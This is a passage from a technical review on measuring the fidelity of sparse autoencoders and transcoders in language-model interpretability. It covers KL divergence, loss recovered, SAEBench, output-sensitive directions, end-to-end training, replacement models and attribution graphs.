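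The results also depend on the text. *Aligned Training* (2026) trains SAEs on the Pile and evaluates them on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, while *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses the Pile for both. Using a different collection for evaluation makes the test harder, and more informative for anyone who plans to use an SAE on new text. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tune their SAEs on conversations that contain the models' own responses. Evaluating these SAEs only on web pages would provide weak evidence of how well they work in conversations.

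Passage length can matter as much as subject. Some GPT-2 SAEs trained on 128-token passages work well up to that length and much worse beyond it. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, so activations at later positions may differ from those the SAE was trained on. A score from short passages would not reveal this problem.

### Rounding errors in computed KL

Small KL values can be wrong because of rounding. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) measures the errors of PyTorch's KL functions. Users had reported impossible negative values since 2019, and the usual advice was to set them to zero. This hides the negative values but doesn't correct errors that leave the result positive.

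The errors arise because KL is a small difference between larger numbers. If the original distribution is (0.5, 0.5) and the new one is (0.501, 0.499), the two terms of the sum are about −0.000999 and +0.001001, which add up to about 0.000002. A rounding error that is small compared with either term can be larger than this total.

With 32-bit numbers, PyTorch's KL formulas for common one-dimensional distributions were accurate when the true KL was between 0.1 and 1. When the true KL was near 10⁻⁷, about 86% of the computed values were off by at least 1%. With 16-bit numbers, similar errors already appeared when the true KL was near 10⁻³.

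Yang and colleagues also compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two copies whose weights were rounded to 8 bits. With 16-bit numbers, PyTorch's standard function underestimated the mean KL for one copy by 19.0% and returned negative values for 30.2% of tokens. For the other copy, the figures were 4.4% and 12.3%. Correcting the function was not enough, because rounding to 16 bits had already made the probabilities it received inaccurate. Computing KL directly from the logits, with a formula that adds only non-negative terms, removed the error.

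Jacopin's KL of 0.070 is large enough that 32-bit rounding should not matter much. Rounding is a bigger concern for tests that barely change the model's output. When Yang and colleagues removed single connections from GPT-2 models, 19% to 59% of the resulting 32-bit KL values were negative or off by more than 10%. These errors were concentrated in values below about 10⁻⁶, so they hardly changed the ranking of the most important connections.

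Two simpler mistakes can cause larger errors. PyTorch's KL divergence function takes log *Q* as its first argument and *P* as its second, so a programmer who follows the order in KL(*P*‖*Q*) can compute the reverse divergence by mistake. By default, the function also divides by the vocabulary size, not just the number of positions, so for a Qwen2.5 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a true KL of 0.07 would come out as about 0.0000005.

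### Whether every change in the distribution matters

Researchers disagree about whether to judge a decomposition by KL or by loss. Those who favor KL argue that a faithful reconstruction should preserve all of the model's probabilities, including those of tokens that did not come next. In an extreme case, substitution could leave the correct token's probability unchanged at every position but rearrange all the others. Loss recovered would be 100%, although the model would often behave differently when generating text.

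The argument for using loss is that some of these changes may be noise that nobody needs to explain. If the substituted run predicts the correct token less well than the original model does, the SAE has probably missed something useful. It is less clear that anything important is missing when only the probabilities of a few wrong tokens have shifted. An SAE that used its limited features to reproduce such details might describe the useful parts of the computation less well.

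But researchers sometimes want to understand a model's mistakes. If a model is confidently wrong about a fact and substitution makes it less confident, the loss falls, so the SAE scores better for failing to reproduce the behaviour under study. KL counts this as a change, which is appropriate when studying the error.

KL also gives little weight to changes in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which are among the least interesting. Each token's term is multiplied by its original probability, so a drop from one in a million to one in two million adds less than 10⁻⁶ nats. A measure that weighted differences in log probability equally across the vocabulary would depend mostly on such tokens.

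Part of the dispute is about how large a change has to be before it means anything. Yang and colleagues ran the same model with and without reusing stored results from earlier tokens, which should give identical results. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the true KL between the runs was 0.0011 nats, so a KL of that size doesn't show that a decomposition has missed anything. The 0.070 that Jacopin reports during injection is more than 60 times larger, though the models and texts differ.

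Rounding accounts only for the smallest differences. Whether a larger change matters depends on what the decomposition is for. KL is the better measure of how well the reconstruction preserves the original model's outputs, because it compares the outputs directly and changes that improve predictions cannot offset changes that worsen them. The loss helps show whether the changes make predictions worse. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the increase in loss, loss recovered and KL side by side.

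Reporting KL is especially useful when loss recovered is close to its maximum. *C²R* (2026) tests a new training method on several kinds of SAE. All kinds except Matryoshka reached full recovery at every sparsity level, so loss recovered couldn't be used to tell which of the others changed the model's outputs least.

### SAEBench

Substitution scores are a standard part of SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs and evaluated them on eight tests. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the full set has 252 SAEs, covering seven kinds of SAE, three dictionary sizes, two models and six sparsity levels. The models are Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs trained on one middle layer of each.

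| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Loss after substitution, on a scale from the zeroed run to the original |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a feature predicts where it is active |
| Sparse probing | How accurately one or a few features identify a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails because a more specific one takes its place |
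| RAVEL | Whether edits to features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, but not its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features for gender, for example, corrects a classifier that relies on gender to predict profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one category's features harms only the classifier for that category |

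The SAEs differed clearly in loss recovered when fewer than 100 features were active. BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven, and ReLU SAEs came last. Between 100 and 500 active features, most of these differences nearly disappeared.

The ranking was quite different on other tests. With 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered for every kind of SAE, but they made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity is necessary but not sufficient.

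Matryoshka's fidelity is probably lower because every nested part must reconstruct the activation, which leaves less freedom to minimise the error of the whole. This requirement also encourages general features to stay general, because the smallest part has no room for many specific ones. On SCR, however, Matryoshka's advantage disappeared in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small model representing the test's concepts less well.

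Chanin later found that SCR and TPP, two of the five tests that Matryoshka SAEs led, are unreliable. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, SCR at its default setting ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP's default score on that data barely correlated with how well the decoder vectors matched the true features. RAVEL's overall score was much more repeatable, and Chanin did not examine absorption. The case for Matryoshka SAEs therefore rests mainly on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

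Newer methods have improved on the original SAEs, but mostly on the measures they target. *Aligned Training* reports better reconstruction than SAEBench's best SAEs after training on 500 million tokens. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* fine-tunes existing SAEs to reconstruct better, but for one such SAE, the accuracy of a classifier using all its features rose only from 93.69% to 93.71%. The SAEs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat the available baselines on SAEBench's sparse probing, but only marginally on a broader set of 113 datasets.

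SAEs can also get fairly good substitution scores when their features are partly random. Korznikov and colleagues ran SAEBench's loss and KL tests on SAEs with fixed random decoder vectors, and these SAEs did only modestly worse than fully trained ones. Their SAEs with partly restricted decoder vectors closely matched trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes did better.

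## Why reconstruction error and output change can disagree

Reconstruction error weights errors in all directions equally, but a model's later layers respond strongly to errors in some directions and hardly at all to errors in others. Two decompositions with the same reconstruction error can therefore change the output by very different amounts, and a decomposition with a larger error can change the output less than one with a smaller error.

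### How KL depends on the direction of an error

Let *d* be the reconstruction minus the original activation, and let Δ_v be the resulting change in the logit of token *v*. The next-token distribution comes from exponentiating the logits, so KL has an exact formula in terms of these changes. The averages are over tokens drawn from the original distribution *P*:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{v \sim P}\left[e^{\Delta_v}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim P}\left[\Delta_v\right]$$

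Adding the same amount to every logit gives a KL of zero, because only differences between logits affect the distribution. When the changes are small, expanding the exponential and the logarithm leaves half the variance of the logit changes:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{v \sim P}\left[\Delta_v\right]$$

The layers after the hook point turn the error into logit changes. For a small error this relation is nearly linear, so Δ ≈ *Jd*, where the matrix *J* (the Jacobian) contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every coordinate of the activation. Substituting this gives

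$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top} H\, d \qquad \text{with} \qquad H = J^{\top}\left(\text{diag}(P) - PP^{\top}\right)J$$

The matrix *H* describes how sensitive the output is to errors in each direction. An error of length ε in a direction with sensitivity *s* gives a KL of about ½*s*ε². There is no term proportional to ε because KL is zero without an error and is never negative. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive the same approximation in *FishBack* to study steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations.

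Suppose an activation has two perpendicular directions with sensitivities of 100 and 1, and errors along them contribute to KL separately:

| Error along the sensitive direction | Error along the insensitive direction | Squared error | Approximate KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.145 |

The first two errors have the same length, but their KL differs by a factor of 100. The last one has over 12 times the squared error of the third but less than one-third of its KL.

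Sensitivity varies more across directions in real models than in this example. Wang and colleagues computed the sensitivities exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and found that they fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective rank of the sensitivities would be 768 if every direction were equally sensitive and 1 if only one direction mattered. The median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the median was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, although this calculation covered only the 50 or so most sensitive directions.

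Directions in which activations vary a lot don't necessarily have much effect on the output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) examined the direction of greatest variance before layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. At every position except the first, the experiment replaced the activation's component in this direction with the component from another text. The KL divergence between the original and modified outputs was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions tested. An SAE trained on reconstruction error still reproduced this direction accurately, and it had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from it.

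A dominant direction can also make FVU misleadingly low. Delisle and Tan show that if the direction accounts for a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the FVU over the other directions is about the reported FVU divided by 1 − *w*. If one direction holds 80% of the variance, for example, a reported FVU of 5% means the SAE misses about 25% of the remaining variance.

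Loss can disagree with both reconstruction error and KL. If *y* is the actual next token, the loss at that position rises by approximately

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{v \sim P}[\Delta_v] - \Delta_y\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{v \sim P}[\Delta_v]$$

The part in brackets is proportional to the size of the error and can be negative, so the loss can fall even as KL rises. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports such a case. With 64 active features, its SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for TopK, and its KL was more than four times TopK's. Yet substituting its reconstruction lowered the loss below the original model's. The paper attributes this to its SAE discarding parts of the activation that do not help prediction. In the same comparison, another method, RouteSAE, had a higher reconstruction error (0.17) than TopK but a KL about a quarter lower.

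### When the approximation fails

The formula assumes small logit changes. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and an error raises one token's logit by 2. The approximation gives a KL of 0.5, and the exact value is 0.43. If the logit rises by 10, the approximation gives 12.5 and the exact value is 4.3, because KL eventually grows in proportion to the logit change instead of its square.

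The approximation can also be far too low. If a token has a probability of 0.1% and its logit rises by 7, the formula gives 0.024 nats, but the exact KL is 0.73. The formula uses the variance under the original distribution, which gives this token almost no weight, even though the token is now more likely than all the others combined.

The other assumption is that the later layers respond linearly. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) tested this by adding vectors of increasing length to the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. KL typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly in a straight line, whereas a quadratic would keep getting steeper.

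SAE errors are often too large for the approximation to be accurate. Korznikov and colleagues measured an explained variance of 0.852 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which corresponds to an error of about 38% of the activation's typical distance from the average. The approximation is therefore better at explaining why directions differ than at predicting a particular KL. Wang and colleagues' tests on small artificial models support using it to explain these differences. Their changes to the activations were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the limit up to which they could guarantee the KL estimate's accuracy. Even so, the direction the approximation identified as least disruptive had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the true one.

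The output's sensitivity to reconstruction error also depends on the layer. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reports that the KL from substituting SAE reconstructions fell from 8.4 nats at layer 4 to 0.77 at layer 30 (converted from bits). A high KL at an early layer could mean that the reconstruction is poor or that the many layers after it amplify a small error. To separate these explanations, the paper measures KL soon after the substitution and again after more layers. An increase shows that the layers between the two measurements amplified the error.

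### SAE errors and random errors of the same length

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's output more than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 Small's residual stream with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. Averaged over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random points, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL ratio was smaller, from 0.9 to 1.7.

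Gurnee ran several controls to find the cause:

- Reconstructions are often shorter than the original activations. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length gave almost no KL, and restoring the reconstruction to full length did not help.
- Random vectors with the same cosine similarity to the original activation as the reconstruction had about the same effect as random points at the same distance.
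- SAE errors at different positions might reinforce one another, while random errors would not. But when he substituted only one token, the KL at that token was still more than twice as high as with a random error.
- The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few extreme tokens did not explain the average. The size of the gap still varied a lot. Some reconstructions were no worse than random errors, and others were much worse.

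Gurnee called the errors pathological, but he also suggested that random directions might be a poor baseline. If many directions have little effect on the model's output, a random error changes the output little. The later sensitivity measurements make this explanation plausible. If only 18 of 768 directions mattered, and mattered equally, an error confined to them would have about 43 times the KL of a random error of the same length.

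Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. One baseline was the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts, and the other was the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. They scaled each difference to the length of the SAE error. Earlier work moved an activation towards another one, which partly erased the original. These baselines avoid that flaw because neither uses the activation being changed.

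The SAE errors still had a much higher KL than fully random ones, but most of the gap disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with different L0 values had nearly the same KL as the baseline. The results varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. They concluded that SAE errors are no longer pathologically high.

This answers the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but at layer 6 they still did about as much damage as a typical difference between activations. An ideal decomposition's errors should do less, because it would leave out mainly what the model does not use.

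The size of the reconstruction error can still be a good guide to output change when the comparison is narrow. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits SAE errors into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. The paper tests each part by adding it back to the reconstruction, using SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Both parts contributed to the increase in loss roughly in proportion to their size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. Reconstruction error is therefore more useful for comparing similar SAEs at one hook point than for comparing different methods or layers.

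### Pruned neurons and transcoders

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of the two measures disagreeing. It tests whether a model's most active MLP neurons can replace a transcoder when the other neurons are removed.

Shabalin and Piotrowski study models with gated MLPs, which multiply the input by two separate matrices. Each neuron multiplies one result by a nonlinear function of the other, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. They treat these two cases as separate features because different inputs produce them. For each token, they keep the *k* activations with the largest absolute values in each layer (*k* = 32, 64 or 128), set the others to zero, and compute the output with the MLP's own final matrix.

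Pruning alone works badly. On Gemma 3 4B it gave a high KL and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. They suggest that the cause is a normalisation step after the MLP, which rescales the output. They then added a learned linear correction to the pruned output *y*:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

The matrix starts as the identity, so training begins from the uncorrected output. It has about 6.6 million entries per layer on Gemma 3 4B. The result is still a sparse decomposition, because applying the matrix to the output is the same as applying it to each neuron's output vector. Training ran for 10,000 steps on web text and minimised a combination of FVU at each layer and KL divergence from the original model.

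With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL than the transcoders but a substantially higher FVU. Shabalin and Piotrowski report the same pattern across models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Their main comparisons use base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, none of which have the separate expert networks that many newer models use.

They also tried two additions to the correction. One was a skip connection, a second matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output. The other gave each active neuron an extra learned contribution. These additions lowered FVU but not KL. In the comparison across models, the transcoders had lower FVU than neurons with the first matrix alone, but higher FVU than neurons with both the first matrix and the skip connection. The skip connection is not sparse, so the lower FVU it gives comes partly from a component that is not divided into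 features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour, because the neurons can preserve the output better than the transcoders while reconstructing the MLP less accurately. The model's uneven sensitivity to different directions makes this likely, and Braun and colleagues found a direct example in a high-variance direction that GPT-2 Small barely uses.

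But the comparison does not show how much of the transcoders' structure is irrelevant. The correction for the neurons was trained partly on KL, and the transcoders did not receive the same correction, so some of the neurons' advantage could come from this training. In the example with two directions, training on KL would favour the error in the last row over the one above it, whatever features the decomposition used. The matrix could also learn to compensate for missing neurons in ways that the original MLP does not.

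To help separate these explanations, researchers could train the same correction on the transcoders' outputs with the same objective, or train the neurons' correction on FVU alone. If the transcoders matched the neurons' KL in the first experiment, or the neurons no longer had the lower KL in the second, the original difference in KL would be weak evidence about which features the model uses. A more direct test would remove the part of the transcoders' reconstruction that the neurons miss and measure the change in KL.

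Even a fair comparison of average KL could miss rare but useful features. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, such as "social security", in Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the phrase for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, compared with 0% for neurons. Each phrase is rare, so losing its feature might hardly change the average KL, even if the feature mattered whenever the phrase appeared.

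The claim that transcoders capture some structure with little effect on typical outputs is therefore well supported. The paper also suggests that much of what transcoders learn has little effect on typical outputs. This stronger claim needs other evidence, such as the paper's tests of how the MLP responds to small input changes and which features reappear with a different random seed.

### Training a decomposition on the output

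If reconstruction error is an imperfect guide to the output, one alternative is to train the SAE on the output itself. Braun and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as end-to-end SAEs. Training updates only the SAE's weights, to minimize the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the SAE's reconstruction substituted in, plus an L1 penalty on the features.

Braun and colleagues also trained a version whose loss includes the squared reconstruction error at all later layers, though not at the hook point. This discourages the SAE from producing the right output through intermediate activations that differ from the original model's. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, which were chosen because all three raise the model's loss by similar amounts. The last column excludes the first position in each text.

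| Training objective | L0 | Increase in loss (nats) | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| KL | 27.5 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| KL and error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The SAE trained on KL needed fewer than half as many active features as the standard SAE to reach the same loss. At the same L0, it increased the loss by less than 45% as much. It took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, and its reconstruction was much worse. A reconstruction with 31% of the original vector's length misses the original by at least 69% of that length. However, each later layer normalises the residual stream before using it, which removes most of the effect of a change in length on the output.

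The KL-trained SAE also had much larger errors at every later layer, so it reached a similar output through different activations. When Braun and colleagues retrained it with another random seed, it learned quite different features, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same outputs. When they added the later-layer errors to the objective, the features were similar across seeds, and the activations in the last few layers were about as accurate as with a standard SAE.

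Lee and Heimersheim later found that the KL of end-to-end SAEs stays low only up to a certain error size. When they lengthened the error vectors beyond their actual size, KL stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, while the curves for standard SAEs stayed close to the realistic baseline. For scale, two unrelated activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. Training on KL apparently produced errors that have little effect on the model's output at their usual size but a large effect when they are much longer. A low KL on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about what happens when researchers change the activations substantially.

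### Adapting the model to its SAE

Another way to reduce the output change is to leave the SAE as it is and adjust the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. It keeps each weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W x \;\rightarrow\; W x + A B x$$

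Training changes only *A* and *B* to minimize the KL divergence between the output distributions of the original model and the adapted model with the SAE inserted. For JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapt only the layers after the SAE, because changing the SAE's input could change L0. With TopK SAEs, whose L0 is fixed, they can adapt every layer.

With 15 million tokens of training, this method removed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss caused by Gemma Scope SAEs, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. It reached the same loss as an end-to-end SAE 3 to 20 times faster on Gemma 2 2B and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama 3.2 1B, although the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss on Llama.

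Running several SAEs at once usually damages the model badly, and adaptation helps here too. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. On SAEBench, it improved sparse probing with one feature from 0.732 to 0.760, but made automated interpretability and absorption very slightly worse.

When Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, the features and their activations stayed exactly the same, but the increase in loss fell by up to about half. Training on KL can therefore produce a large improvement without finding better features, which matters when comparing neurons and transcoders.

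### What a low KL is worth after training on KL

If an SAE was trained only to reconstruct activations, a low KL divergence from the model's original outputs is fairly independent evidence that the SAE has kept what the model uses. If the SAE was trained to reduce KL, a low value mainly shows that the training worked. Testing on new text rules out memorisation, but it cannot show whether the SAE found the model's own features or another set that produces similar outputs.

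Braun and colleagues defend training on KL by arguing that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible. This is a good reason to prefer KL to reconstruction error as an objective, since it may not be worth using many features to reduce errors that hardly affect the output. But training on KL makes other checks more important, especially of the error at later layers and the response to larger changes in the activations. Comparing methods on KL is also fair only if each had a similar opportunity to train on it.

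A low KL after low-rank adaptation means that the SAE and the adapted model together behave much like the original model. Researchers can study this combination in its own right. If they treat it as their model, the SAE has no reconstruction error, because the later layers receive only its features. However, the features may affect the original model's unadapted later layers differently, and if the adaptation also covers earlier layers, the activations that the SAE reads have changed too. The KL before adaptation is therefore the relevant measure of the SAE for explaining the original model.

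## Replacing every layer at once

Replacing one MLP's output with a transcoder's reconstruction measures how well that transcoder substitutes for the MLP. Tracing a whole computation through features requires replacing every MLP at once. The result is called a replacement model, and it keeps the original attention layers, embeddings and unembedding matrix. Replacing all the MLPs usually degrades the model's outputs more than replacing any one of them, because each layer's input then contains the errors from all earlier layers.

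### How errors compound

Let *x* be the input to one layer's MLP in the original model, and *x* + δ the input at the same place in the replacement model. With *M* for the MLP and *T* for its transcoder, the error in the layer's output has two parts:

$$T(x+\delta) - M(x) = \underbrace{T(x+\delta) - M(x+\delta)}_{\text{transcoder's own error}} + \underbrace{M(x+\delta) - M(x)}_{\text{inherited error}}$$

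The inherited error is the change in the original MLP's output caused by the altered input, so even a perfect transcoder would produce it. Both parts of the error enter the residual stream, which also carries δ forward to the next layer.

How fast the total error grows depends on how the errors from different layers relate to one another. Suppose each of 26 layers adds an error of length 1. Their sum has a length of about 5 if they point in unrelated directions and 26 if they all point the same way. If they all point the same way and each layer also makes the incoming error 20% longer, the total is about 570. However, the residual stream also grows with depth in many models, and because later layers normalise their input, this growth makes errors from earlier layers relatively smaller.

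The transcoder's own error can also increase, because transcoders usually train only on the original model's activations, and *x* + δ may be unlike any of them. A small δ can push a feature's pre-activation across its threshold, switching the feature on or off. In a CLT, a feature switched on by mistake writes to its own layer and all later ones.

### Three protocols for testing a decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, distinguish three ways to run the substitution test:

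| Protocol | MLPs replaced | Input to each transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | One at a time | The original model's residual stream |
| Clean-input | All | The original model's residual stream, saved from an unmodified run |
| Error-propagating | All | The replacement model's own residual stream |

Under the clean-input protocol, errors affect the output but not the input to any encoder. Only the error-propagating protocol runs the replacement model as a standalone model.

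If every transcoder computed exactly the same function as its MLP, every layer would receive the correct input and produce the correct output, so all three protocols would show no increase in loss. An approximate decomposition should show some gap, since replacing four MLPs ought to do more damage than replacing one. Transcoders that do well on one kind of input and very badly on the other are more worrying, because the MLP they are meant to imitate computes the same function on both.

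### Training under one protocol and testing under another

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71 nats. They trained BatchTopK transcoders with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's outputs. They trained each set under one protocol and tested it under all three. The table gives their main results for per-layer transcoders. "From" marks the lowest value in a group.

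| Training protocol | Test | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 |
| Single-layer | All four MLPs replaced | 0.56–0.99 |
| Clean-input | Clean-input | from 0.18 |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9–3.5 |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | from 0.32 |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6–2.2 |

CLTs showed the same pattern. Across the sweep, the increase in loss was 3 to 20 times larger under one all-layer protocol than under the other. An increase of 2.9 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by 18. Even the good scores correspond to a model trained with much less compute. The original model's loss was 0.13 nats above its final value after 27% of training, and 0.31 nats above it after only 8%.

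For the transcoders trained one layer at a time, compounding seems to have added roughly 10% to 30% to the damage from replacing all four MLPs. If the four separate increases added up, the total would be between 0.52 and 0.76 nats, but the measured range is 0.56 to 0.99. This effect is modest, but the model has only four layers.

The much larger failures have a different cause. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with error propagation learn to compensate for each other's systematic errors. For example, if the first transcoder always leaves out some component of its MLP's output, the second one can learn to supply it when trained on KL. The second transcoder then adds the component again when it is given a clean input, which already contains it.

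The failure on clean inputs is the stronger evidence against these transcoders as explanations, because the original MLPs receive clean inputs. Transcoders trained on clean inputs, by contrast, fail on inputs that the original model never produces. An explanation of the original model's normal behaviour might not need to cover those inputs, but a replacement model that has to run on its own must handle them.

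All of the transcoders in this sweep were trained on KL. Most published ones are trained on reconstruction error, where each layer's target is the true MLP output, so correcting another layer's mistake doesn't reduce the loss. The sweep therefore shows a risk of training several layers jointly on the output, but it doesn't show that ordinary transcoders compensate in this way. Training on reconstruction error also gave more consistent features across random seeds. The average cosine similarity between a per-layer transcoder feature and its closest match in another run was 0.81 after training on reconstruction error and 0.44 after training on KL. For CLTs the figures were 0.61 and 0.35.

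Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which splits the model's weight matrices into simple parts and uses only the parts needed for each token. It increased loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under every protocol. They attribute this stability to keeping the original model's architecture and to removing many different combinations of unneeded parts during training. But transcoders were more accurate whenever their training and test protocols matched, and in the single-layer test VPD's increase in loss was about twice that of the transcoders trained for that test. VPD is also sensitive to which unneeded parts are removed. A 20-step search for a harmful combination gave a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, and a 160-step search gave 25 nats.

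### Replacement models at Anthropic

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the largest published test of a CLT replacement model. They trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku to minimize reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

| Model | Features | L0 | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
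| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

These errors are averages over layers, and every encoder received the original model's activations, so the averages don't include the way errors compound from one layer to the next. Ameisen and colleagues included this effect by running the replacement model for the 18-layer model with attention working normally and each layer's errors passing to later layers. Its most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Agreement rose with the number of features. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders, and both did better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

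The 50% is not comparable with top-1 agreement over ordinary text. The prompts were random passages, limited to those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with a probability below 80%. Excluding high-probability predictions makes the test harder, because a small error can change the top token when two tokens have similar probabilities, though excluding incorrect predictions may make it easier. Like any top-1 score, the 50% also doesn't measure how much the probabilities changed.

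Even so, with an average error of about 11.5% per layer, the replacement model's top prediction differed from the original model's on half of these prompts. A circuit traced through the replacement model would often explain an output that the original model did not give.

### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem with the corrected model that they build for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and save its internal values, then make three changes to it:

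- CLT features take the place of the MLPs.
- Attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, keep their saved values. So do the denominators that each normalisation step divides by.
- An error node at every layer and token position adds whatever the features failed to reconstruct there.

If *y* is the true MLP output on this prompt and *ŷ* the CLT's reconstruction, the error node is the fixed vector *y* − *ŷ*. The layer's output is then

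$$\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$$

Every layer therefore receives the correct input, and the logits match the original model's.

This match is not evidence that the CLT is good, because it would hold for any CLT. Even if the CLT had random weights, the error nodes would correct its useless reconstruction. If no feature were ever active, the error nodes would contain all of the MLP outputs except any constant terms, and the next-token distribution would still be identical. A mismatch would only indicate a bug or rounding error.

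The construction is designed to make the interactions between features easy to calculate. Attention and normalisation are the only other nonlinear steps between one feature and the next, and freezing them makes each feature's pre-activation a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes, plus any constant terms. Researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, with an arrow from each source to each node it affects. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source program that builds such graphs. It traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

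The drawback of freezing attention is that the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature, at the correct option, for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there unexplained. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes their share of the influence as often non-trivial, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example, a request for malware, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the model's refusal came from,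 even though the output match was as exact as on any other prompt.

### Replacement and completeness scores

A useful measure of a local replacement model is how much of its computation passes through features and how much through error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, both based on the share of a node's input that comes from each source. They calculate each share by dividing the absolute value of the contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions to that node. For example, if a feature receives 2.5 from another feature, 1.0 from an embedding and −1.5 from an error node, the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%.

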